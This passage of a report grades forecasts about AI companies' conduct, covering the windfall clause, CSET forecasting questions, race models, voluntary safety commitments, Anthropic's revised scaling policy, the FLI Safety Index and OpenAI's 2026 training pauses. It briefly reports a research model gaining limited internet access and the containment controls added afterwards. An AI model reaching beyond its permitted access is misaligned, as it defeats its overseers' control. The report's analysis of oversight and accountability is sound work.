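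- In 2020 they predicted the first language model with 10 trillion parameters. Their evidence was that Microsoft had demonstrated a way to train models of up to 32 trillion, which is not the same as finishing one.
- In 2018 they predicted a significant breakthrough by a laboratory in China. Part of their evidence was a competition at a conference that had ended a week before they published the forecast.

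If we count the first two and the "goes dark" forecast as partials, the record becomes 13 hits, 6 partials and 11 misses. The strict hit rate falls from 53% to 43%, but the rate with half credit for partials falls only from 58% to 53%. Benaich and Hogarth disclosed in 2018 that they had financial interests in some of the companies they wrote about, including Alphabet, Facebook and Microsoft, though nothing in the grades suggests that this affected them.

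Outsiders have provided two rough checks. In Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020), 31 people forecast how many of that year's eight predictions the authors would later mark as true. The median forecast was 4, and the authors marked 5 as true. The difference is too small to show whether the authors forecast better than expected or graded more kindly. In *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions*, a LessWrong post, a reader graded predictions from the 2024 edition and agreed with the authors' grades for those about an AI-written paper, Apple's on-device AI, investment in humanoid robots and AI video games. However, those were mostly clear-cut cases, and the authors tend to grade generously when a prediction half succeeds.

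The authors say most of their predictions are of unusual events, so a hit rate near 50% could reflect real skill. But they didn't give a probability for any of the 30 predictions, so we can't tell how much skill it reflects.

### The Windfall Clause

A windfall clause is a promise by an AI company to give away a large share of its profits if they ever become extraordinarily large. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute set out the idea in early 2020. They meant profits that a company could earn only through a transformative breakthrough in AI, and they measured those profits relative to world economic output.

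The promise would work like an income tax, with higher rates on higher slices of profit. If the world economy produces $100 trillion a year, a company might promise nothing on its first $100 billion of profit (0.1% of world output), 1% of profit between $100 billion and $1 trillion (1% of output), and 20% of profit between $1 trillion and $10 trillion (10% of output). These rates are only an illustration. Under them, the company would owe nothing on a profit of $50 billion, but $209 billion on a profit of $2 trillion (1% of $900 billion plus 20% of $1 trillion).

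The main argument for making the promise early is that companies give up almost nothing at that point, because none knows whether it will make such profits and none has a fortune to defend yet. A company that promises early might also gain goodwill from employees and the public. The main difficulty is enforcement. A company that rich could move profits into other businesses or find a reason to rewrite the promise, and few outsiders would have the power to stop it. OpenAI's capped-profit company used a similar idea, and OpenAI removed the caps in 2025, before any investor is known to have reached one.

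The Metaculus question *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (AABoyles, 2020) opened on 3 May 2020 and drew 121 forecasters. By the end, they gave a 1% chance that a major company would commit to such a clause by 2025, and Metaculus resolved the question as "no". OpenAI's cap was already in place when the question opened, so Metaculus evidently did not count it as a windfall clause.

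A forecast of 1% for something that doesn't happen has a Brier score of 0.0001, which is almost perfect. But forecasters could change their answers until 1 January 2025, so the 1% forecast deserves as little credit as the late forecasts on OpenAI's assist clause. The table uses two hypothetical crowds that both finished at 1% to show how much the result could depend on when forecasts are scored. All the earlier probabilities in the table are invented.

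| When we score the crowd | Doubtful crowd | Brier score | Undecided crowd | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening, May 2020 | 10% | 0.01 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Midpoint, September 2022 | 4% | 0.0016 | 15% | 0.0225 |
| Close, January 2025 | 1% | 0.0001 | 1% | 0.0001 |

The undecided crowd's score is sixteen times worse than the doubtful crowd's at the opening, but the two scores are identical at the close. We therefore can't tell from a final probability of 1% whether Metaculus had an undecided or a doubtful crowd in 2020.

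Metaculus has a partial solution called a spot score, which judges the crowd on its forecast at a single chosen moment. For the windfall question, that moment was 5 May 2020, two days after the question opened. Such an early date gives the crowd no credit for updating as the deadline approached, but few people may have answered by then, so the score may reflect only a handful of early forecasters.

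Even a good early score would need to be compared with a baseline. Companies rarely adopt an unfamiliar promise that academics have just proposed. Someone who knew nothing about AI and gave every such proposal a 5% chance would have scored 0.0025 on this question from the first day, so the crowd would have had to start below 5% to do better.

The forecasters seem to have doubted more than the timing. By late 2025, Metaculus users also gave only a 1% chance that a windfall clause would have been activated by five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Activation would require a company to make the promise and then earn enough to trigger it, so the low figure could reflect doubt about either.

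### Papers and job advertisements

CSET, the Georgetown research centre, started a forecasting site called Foretell in 2020. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) reports that the site had about 1,000 registered forecasters that October, most of them graduate students. Foretell later became INFER and then the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has closed and left an archive.

Page and colleagues wanted to use narrow questions to inform broad ones, such as whether the technology industry and the military are drifting apart. They described a possible future, listed the trends that would lead to it, and chose something countable to represent each trend. Forecasters then predicted the counts. CSET compared the forecasts with a projection of past data, so that a large gap would alert policymakers to a change.

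CSET used this method on openness. If companies are becoming more secretive, they should publish fewer papers relative to the research they do. Outsiders can't observe how much research a company does, so CSET used the company's job advertisements for machine learning researchers as a stand-in. Page and Heston (2020) reported in *The U.S. AI Industry's Demand for AI-Skilled Researchers Is Increasing* that publications by Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft had stayed roughly constant from 2013 to 2019 while these advertisements rose steeply, which would fit growing secrecy.

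In August 2020, CSET asked what the ratio of papers to job advertisements would be for the five companies that year. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will the ratio of AI publications to machine learning research job* (2020) records the final answers of 50 forecasters.

| Papers per advertisement in 2020 | Crowd's final probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.3 | 4% | |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 11% | |
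| Above 0.6, up to 0.9 | 38% | |
| Above 0.9, up to 1.2 | 40% | Happened |
| Above 1.2 | 7% | |

When a question has several possible answers, the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all of them, so it runs from 0 to 2 and isn't comparable with the scores for yes-or-no questions. The crowd scored 0.52. A forecast of 20% for each of the five ranges would have scored 0.80.

The crowd correctly expected the ratio to rise above its previous levels. On comparable data, it had been 0.66 in 2017, 0.44 in 2018 and 0.57 in 2019, so a forecaster who relied on those figures would have chosen the second range. But CSET told forecasters that the ratio had reached 0.85 by 15 October, and the question stayed open until 7 December. The archive has no history of the crowd's forecasts, so we don't know whether people already expected the rise in August or relied on the update.

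It is even less clear whether the rise means the five companies became more open in 2020. The pandemic is a more likely explanation, because it led Google and others to slow their hiring, and fewer job advertisements would raise the ratio even if the companies published no more than before. The forecast was precise enough to resolve, but the ratio was a poor measure of openness. It counted a minor paper the same as a major one, so a company could have hidden its most important model and still improved its score by publishing many small papers. The list also didn't name OpenAI or DeepMind, whose decisions about publishing mattered most.

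### Protests and defence contracts

CSET came closer to asking about company conduct with *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement* (Page, 2021), which studied how the relationship between the US Defense Department and Silicon Valley might change. Page worked with 17 experts from the armed forces, universities and companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ten expected the relationship to improve over five years, five expected no change and two expected it to get worse. Page then compared their forecasts on 19 measures with those of nearly 400 Foretell users.

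One measure was the chance that employees at one of the five large technology companies would organise a protest within a year against its work for the Defense Department. The experts gave an average of 46%, and the Foretell users 25%. Experts who were optimistic about the companies' relationship with the department gave 38% and the others gave 56%, so the Foretell users thought a protest less likely than either group did.

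The question was never officially resolved, and a version of it in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be an organized employee protest* (2022) was suspended. At the time, Google was seeking a share of a new Pentagon cloud contract, and Fortune (2021) reported that it was unclear whether the work would conflict with the company's AI principles. The best-known protest of those months, an open letter by Google and Amazon employees in October 2021, wouldn't have counted because it opposed the companies' contract with the Israeli government. The crowd's Brier score was 0.06 and the experts' was 0.21 if no protest qualified, or 0.56 and 0.29 if one did. It seems more likely that none did, but a small protest that got little press coverage could reverse which group did better.

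The experts may have given too much weight to the 2018 protest against Project Maven, which The Next Web called the last time Google's staff successfully limited the company's defence work. A memorable success can make another protest seem more likely than it is. Employees organised again over Pentagon work, but years too late to count for the 2021 question. Fortune (2026) reported that an open letter had gathered around a thousand signatures, while one employee said it was now harder to organise inside the company.

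CSET also asked how much the Defense Department would be paying the five companies by mid-2024. The total for the year to March 2021 was $878 million. The experts expected $1.6 billion a year on average, and the crowd expected $1.4 billion. This was the most useful question in the study, because the experts' answers to it tracked their overall optimism more closely than any other measure did. The outcome would have shown whether the more or the less optimistic experts better understood the companies' relationship with the department. But RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the combined annual dollar amount of DoD contracts* (2021) shows that the organisers cancelled the question in January 2022, after losing access to the commercial database that held the figures.

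Later events support the shared expectation of growth but don't show how much growth there was. In December 2022 Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle won shares of the $9 billion cloud contract, but that figure is a ceiling, and CSET's question counted only money the department had formally committed. The idea of a rift was also open to doubt from the start, because Tech Inquiry, a watchdog group, found that among well-known technology companies only Facebook, Apple and Twitter seemed to be staying out of major military and police contracts.

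One question on defence spending did resolve. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI research* (2020), the crowd gave a 35% probability to the correct range, $400 million to $500 million, and 33% to anything higher. But the department sets its own research spending, so we can learn little from this about how companies behave.

### Why skill on technical questions may not carry over

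Crowd forecasts have a mixed record on technical progress in AI, though people who trust them often cite that record. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI risk, commissioned 111 questions from Metaculus, with prizes for good forecasts. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyses the 69 questions that had resolved clearly by June 2023.

The questions covered AI benchmark scores, computing power, the number of papers in particular fields, and economic figures such as company valuations. The crowd's forecasts were only slightly better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible range. They beat that baseline on about 70% of questions. Their average score was 0.70, where zero matches the baseline and higher is better, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. Scores were low despite the prize money, although Prieto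 suggested that the questions may have been harder.

The errors also differed by subject. Forecasters in the tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of papers. Their accuracy on one subject is therefore weak evidence of their accuracy on another, including company conduct, which was not among the tournament's four subjects.

Conduct is probably harder to forecast. Benchmark scores and computing power usually have a history that forecasters can extend, and thousands of researchers contribute to them, so one person's change of mind makes little difference. A decision to drop a pledge may depend on a few executives, and the best evidence is often private. In January 2016, for example, readers of Sutskever's emails knew much more about OpenAI's future openness than any crowd could have. A larger crowd doesn't help if nobody in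 it has seen the emails. In Prieto's data, adding forecasters made no measurable difference even on technical questions, although each question already had at least 25.

Yet crowds may score better on conduct, because many of the questions are easy. The windfall question and the one on whether OpenAI would trigger its assist clause before 2026 were both about whether a company would do something unusual and costly by a deadline. The answer to both was "no", which a forecaster who always predicts no change would have got right. Later questions on whether companies would pause training are similar in form.

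A harder test would use promises that companies had already made and might keep or break. In June 2020, for instance, a forecasting platform could have asked whether Amazon would let its one-year moratorium on police use of face recognition expire. Campaigners had good reasons to expect it would, but Amazon extended the moratorium.

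## Voluntary safety commitments, 2019 to 2026

No major company adopted a windfall clause, but from 2023 the leading AI developers promised to test their models for dangerous abilities and guard them against theft. Some also promised to stop work if they couldn't make a model safe enough. Researchers had been asking since 2013 when a company would show that kind of restraint while its rivals pressed ahead.

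### When a company would hold back

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of care from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is also the probability that its AI turns out safe. If the winner chooses 0.7, for example, the chance of disaster is 30%.

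Teams also mind losing, to a degree that the model calls enmity. At 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team that wants to win trims its precautions to get ahead, the others respond, and this continues until nobody gains by trimming further. If no team knows how skilled anyone is, the risk of disaster at that point is

$$1 - \frac{\mu}{en}$$

where $n$ is the number of teams, $e$ is their enmity and $\mu$ is the most skill a team can have. (The risk is zero if $\mu$ is at least as large as $en$.) The table uses $\mu = 1$, which means that a team can gain as much by dropping every precaution as it could from the greatest possible skill.

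| Risk of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity of 1, skills unknown | 50% | 80% |
| Enmity of 1, everyone's skills known | 67% | 83% |
| Enmity of 0.5, skills unknown | 0% | 60% |
| Enmity of 0.5, everyone's skills known | 42% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity and more knowledge of each other's skill all increase the risk here. However, extra teams can make the race safer if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own. The model also assumes a single winner and equally hostile teams, so the percentages show whether each factor raises or lowers risk but don't estimate the real danger. Still, the AI industry of 2026 looks more like the right-hand column than the left, because several strong developers are closely matched and publish their models' test scores.

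Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, were more hopeful. All three worked at OpenAI. They thought that many companies would like the whole industry to be careful, but that each could gain by cutting corners. In their analysis, a company will take care if

$$pa + (1-p)b > pc + (1-p)d$$

where $p$ is the probability that its rival takes care too. The company gets $a$ if both take care, $b$ if it alone does, $c$ if it alone cuts corners and $d$ if both do.

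Suppose these payoffs are 8, 0, 10 and 4 (invented numbers). The company does better by cutting corners, whatever it expects its rival to do. If regulators or customers impose a penalty of 3 on any company that cuts corners, $c$ falls from 10 to 7 and $d$ from 4 to 1. Taking care is then the better choice as long as the company thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Partial trust and partial outside pressure can therefore be enough when combined.

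Askell and colleagues also compared the American nuclear industry's inspection of its own plants, through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, with the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. They suggested that the nuclear scheme, which most people consider more successful, may work better because a government regulator monitors it and can impose real sanctions. They offered their work as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios, not as a prediction.

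In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues wrote that outsiders could rarely tell whether an AI company was following its own principles. Airline passengers, by comparison, rely on laws, technical standards and institutions rather than a manufacturer's publicity about safety. They wanted AI companies to make claims specific enough to be proved false, and to show confidential material to independent auditors who could check those claims. Nobody had yet settled how to audit an AI system or who should pay for it. They also warned that verification would not be enough unless governments and standards bodies gave companies a reason to behave well.

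This advice is compatible with the race model, in which more information makes things worse, because the two concern different kinds of information. A company may feel pressure to hurry if it learns how close its rival is, but if it learns that the rival is being careful, it can be careful too. Ideally, a safety audit should show how careful a company is and reveal as little as possible about its progress.

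In *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, Cihon, Schuett and Baum (2021) examined who could influence a company from inside or outside, and thought pressure worked best when different groups combined. Hundreds of Amazon employees asked the company in 2018 to stop selling face recognition to the police, and shareholders tried to restrict or investigate the sales in 2019 and 2020. Both efforts failed, and Amazon changed course only in June 2020, when several kinds of pressure came together. Cihon and colleagues added that AI engineers had power because they were hard to replace, and could lose it if the labour market changed. Staff influence over military work did fade at Google, although nobody has shown that the labour market was the reason.

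### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

- attack their own models in search of faults, and have outsiders do so too
- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect their model weights
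- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- publish their models' abilities and limits
- study risks to society
- use AI on large problems such as climate change

The July text applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so a company could have complied without changing how it handled its existing products. The September text covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

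Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests, using the commitments' own wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three tests: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had passed.

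OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, Apple scored lowest with 13%, and the average was 53%. The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group on AI safety, and each scored at least 60%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

The 17% figure is a better measure of disclosure than of security, because companies have good reason not to describe their defences to potential thieves, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Some signatories also do very little model development.

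A high score doesn't show that the commitments changed a company's behaviour either. OpenAI had already invited outside experts to attack GPT-4 before the company signed. To separate new behaviour from old, Wang and colleagues suggested that companies report what they had done because of a commitment six months after making it. The White House hadn't asked for such a report. Outsiders had few ways of checking the promises it collected, a problem Brundage and colleagues had warned about in 2020.

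### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to explain what level of risk it would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

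The promise to publish is unusually easy to grade because it called for a specific action by a deadline. Most of the large American developers published something. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral, a French company, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that signed under its earlier name, Zhipu, had not published a framework by June 2026, 16 months after the deadline.

The promise not to develop a dangerous model is much harder to grade, because each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable and whether its models pose them.

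### How a frontier safety framework works

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Since then, 11 other companies have adopted similar documents, according to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment on the blog of GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance. Most of the frameworks follow roughly the same steps, shown here with an example from Anthropic:

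1. The company names a danger, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.
2. It sets a threshold. Anthropic's is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such a weapon.
3. It tests its models to see whether they have reached the threshold.
4. If a model has reached it, the company adds stronger safeguards. Anthropic uses software that blocks dangerous questions and answers, and tighter security against theft.
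5. If the safeguards aren't ready, someone has to decide whether to wait.

Anthropic first applied these stronger safeguards in May 2025. The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would be a clear signal to other companies and to governments, but the tests were much less conclusive. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer show that the risk is low. But passing the tests doesn't show that the risk is high, because answering questions is easier than working in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

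Companies also differ on who makes the final decision on a release. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and reviewers for the Future of Life Institute couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without its executives' agreement. Even a framework with good tests may therefore leave the decision to the people with the most to gain from a release.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

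Anthropic's 2023 policy went further than most by committing the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures.

Anthropic's promise always had an exception, which in 2023 covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic made the exception much broader. If a competitor reached one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own. It would then have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

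On 24 February 2026, the day of the Defense Secretary's ultimatum over military use, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0.

| | Versions from 2023 to 2025 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause, unless the exception applies | No general promise to pause; delays in two situations |
| Current safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required, whatever competitors do |
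| Protecting weights from theft by governments | Required at a later threshold | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Reports on overall risk | Not required | Every three to six months |
| Future safety goals | Stricter levels, mostly undefined | A published list of specific but non-binding goals |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes two situations in which the company would still delay a very powerful model. If Anthropic was clearly ahead, it would wait until it had a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it lost its lead. If every competitor with a comparable model had strong safeguards, Anthropic would wait until its own safeguards matched theirs.

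These two promises do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic has not committed to waiting in that case, which roughly matches the most dangerous case in the 2013 race model. It is also the case in which waiting alone would hurt Anthropic the most and might achieve the least.

Anthropic's main argument for the change was that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. In the terms Askell and colleagues used in 2019, it had decided that its exposure was too high. It also argued that politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged that security against the most capable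 governments was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by making its future safety levels easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the policy's purpose. The old policy had also given the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

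### Reactions to version 3.0

Williams and Freund, writing for themselves and not for GovAI, initially disliked the change but came to see it more favourably. They worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their promises without adding new reports. They also noted that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from the public reports, which they called "grading its own homework". Anthropic must seek an outside review only if a report covers an extremely capable model and leaves out important information.

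But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they preferred an honest statement to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also argued that if Anthropic believes this is a collective action problem, it should be pushing harder for regulation.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic was right to announce the change before it had to break the old policy, but he thought it had still broken a promise people had relied on. He quoted Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". Habryka considered the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but still wanted people to hold the company accountable. Otherwise, companies can gain trust by making promises and then drop them without consequence.

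Anthropic could reply that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that the exception was in writing. This is a reasonable defence of the policy's text, but a weaker defence of what staff said about it. When a critic complained that the policy didn't say when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, answered that the conditions were very clear and accused the critic of not having read the policy.

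Hubinger also forecast a substantial chance that the commitments would at some point force Anthropic to pause. Habryka opened a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 its probability had fallen to about 0%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, had called Anthropic's policy empty from the start and asked people to judge his cynicism only by how things end up. His prediction about the pause came true in less than two and a half years. But this test has no deadline, so any promise a company is still keeping counts as one it hasn't broken yet. "Empty" was also too strong, because the policy led Anthropic to build safeguards against biological weapons that it still uses.

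Mowshowitz had more hope for a company taking a stand now than for a promise to take one later, and he credited Anthropic for its refusal in the military dispute. The events of February 2026 fit this view well. In the same week, Anthropic gave up a promise about a future decision and kept a limit that was already costing it money.

### The AI Safety Index

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, under 37 headings in six areas. Most of the evidence came from public documents and news reports, and five of the companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and could weigh the evidence within each area as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades on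 a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and a C 2.0.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
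| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

"Existential safety" means a company's plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Every company did poorly on it, including those that publish the most research on the subject.

The institute also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Anthropic made its pledge depend on competitors, and OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. According to the reviewers, Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta had also retreated.

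One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and Williams and Freund feared something similar. The dates only partly support this view, because OpenAI added its clause about competitors in 2025, before Anthropic published version 3.0. Anthropic's broader exception of October 2024 came before OpenAI's clause, and OpenAI may have followed that example, or both companies may have been responding to the same competition.

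The grades are expert opinions, and another panel might have given higher ones. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt, since their customers add their own safeguards. The finding about pause pledges depends less on the panel's opinions, because anyone can compare the pledges' old and new texts.

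In the first half of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But the institute found that each would act only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. The proposals also don't settle what would start or end a pause. Each company is waiting until it can trust the others enough, which is the kind of problem Askell and colleagues described.

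### Frameworks that became law

A 2023 prediction that voluntary frameworks would achieve nothing would have been wrong. Anthropic hoped its policy would encourage competitors to write their own and then influence legislation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act now require the largest developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic said the principles behind the voluntary frameworks helped inform these rules, and Williams and Freund agreed that the frameworks served as a foundation for them.

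Lawmakers could point to safety frameworks that several companies had already written, which made it harder for the industry to argue that requiring them was impractical. This is almost the opposite of what Wagner feared in 2018, when he described ethics as a way to escape regulation. We can't tell whether the laws would have passed without the frameworks, although the EU had been working on its AI Act since before any company published one.

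The laws do less to protect the individual promises. A company still writes most of its own framework, and can set its thresholds high or describe its safeguards loosely. Anthropic also keeps its legal obligations in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so that the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The promise to pause was in that policy, so Anthropic was free to remove it even after California passed its law.

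Companies have not consistently supported regulation either. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that the public statements of leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were more reassuring than their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation.

### OpenAI's pauses and the forecasts

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. Axios reported that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection, and that a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to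 halt.

These pauses are good evidence against the view that competition prevents any company from stopping alone. OpenAI didn't wait for its rivals to agree. But the September pause lasted only 11 days, and OpenAI was responding to something that had already gone wrong. In their frameworks, companies had promised to stop earlier, when a test showed that a model was becoming too dangerous for the available safeguards. No company is known to have paused for that reason.

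Metaculus forecasters had considered two versions of the question. One of them, *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023), asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 because it had detected dangerous capabilities. Fifty-two forecasters took part, and the question resolved "no" for all three companies.

In *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024), Metaculus asked whether any of the three companies would announce, before 2026, a halt to all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. At one point, 85 forecasters gave this a 2.5% chance, and by late 2025, 129 forecasters gave it 0.1%.

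OpenAI's pauses came too late to count against these forecasts, since the first was more than seven months after the later deadline. The August pause wouldn't have counted for the second question anyway, because it covered only some reinforcement learning. The September pause might have counted, depending on whether "most capable models" meant every run above some size. If no company announced a qualifying pause before 2026, the 2.5% forecast has a Brier score of about 0.0006, though "no" was easy to predict here, as it was for the windfall clause.

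The timing of the pauses shows how little we can infer about later years from those forecasts. OpenAI's August pause came nearly three years after the first question opened, and then two pauses came within about five weeks. Anyone who extrapolated only from the record of no pauses would have given a very low probability for 2026 too. But by then companies were running more powerful models that could act on their own, and a serious incident had become more likely.

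### The September 2026 accord

AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, while OpenAI's second pause was still in force. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI of every kind. On 3 December, Reuters reported, the White House set deadlines for the accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

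These terms improve on the White House commitments of 2023 in two ways. The deadlines are close and specific, so outsiders will soon know whether a company has missed one. The companies have also promised to let someone else examine their conduct, which Brundage and colleagues had recommended six years earlier.

The accord is voluntary and has no penalties for a company that misses a date. Judging by the nuclear and chemical industries, this is a serious weakness. But the government can put pressure on the signatories in other ways. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its release, citing national security. A company that remembers this may take a promise to the White House more seriously than its wording requires, but the pressure depends on the priorities of whoever is in office.

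A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor. Brundage and colleagues thought an audit was worth having only if the auditor had enough information and strong reasons to tell the truth. Whether these audits meet that standard will depend on what the auditors can see, who pays them and whether they can publish criticism of the company they audit.

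## Which forecasters and which kinds of reasoning did better

Nobody knows yet whether the auditors that six companies agreed to hire by the end of 2026 will change how those companies behave. Anyone trying to forecast this could start by checking who got similar forecasts right and how each forecaster reasoned.

### Twenty-seven forecasts

The table shows grades for 27 forecasts from 2015 to 2021. Insiders are people who founded, ran or spoke for the company concerned. Critics include critical scholars and the campaigners and journalists who made similar arguments. The table leaves out recommendations and claims that can no longer be tested, such as Piper's about Google's council.

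The main reason is one of five:

- intentions: what a company, or its customers, plan to do
- incentives: what a company stands to gain or lose
- power: who can block a decision, or force one by leaving
- base rates: what usually happens in comparable cases
- pressure: what the public or the law will demand

The verdicts and categories are this report's own judgments, and no outside panel has checked them. The reasons given for crowds and market analysts are partly guesses, because few of them explained their forecasts.

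| Forecaster | Type | What they expected | Main reason | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2015 | Insider | OpenAI would share everything it developed | Intentions | Wrong | No deadline |
| Sutskever, 2016, in private | Insider | OpenAI would share less as AI advanced | Intentions | Right | No deadline |
| Brockman, 2017, in private | Insider | OpenAI would be a for-profit from 2018 | Intentions | Right | Missed |
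| Musk, 2017, in private | Insider | Key people's greatest power was to leave | Power | Right | No deadline |
| Sutskever and Brockman, 2017, in private | Insider | OpenAI would matter more than anyone who left | Power | Wrong | No deadline |
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Insider | OpenAI would publish less, for safety | Intentions | Mixed | No deadline |
| OpenAI, 2019 | Insider | Commercial products would wait | Intentions | Wrong | No deadline |
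| Crootof, 2019 | Governance researcher | A norm of careful publication was forming | Pressure | Wrong | No deadline |
| Floridi, 2019 | Governance researcher | EU ethics guidelines would inform a law | Pressure | Right | No deadline |
| Wagner, 2018 | Critic | The EU would act only after public violations | Pressure | Wrong | No deadline |
| EFF, 2019 | Critic | Companies would become more secretive | Incentives | Right | No deadline |
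| TechCrunch, 2019 | Critic | The need for profit would influence OpenAI | Incentives | Right | No deadline |
| Irpan, 2019 | Critic | OpenAI would move further towards profit | Incentives | Right | No deadline |
| Greenfield, 2019 | Critic | No ethics panel would block what the market wanted | Incentives | Mixed | No deadline |
| Mittelstadt, 2019 | Critic | Developers would not soon face stronger accountability | Power | Right | On time |
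| Ochigame, 2019 | Critic | Companies would back mild laws and oppose bans | Incentives | Right | No deadline |
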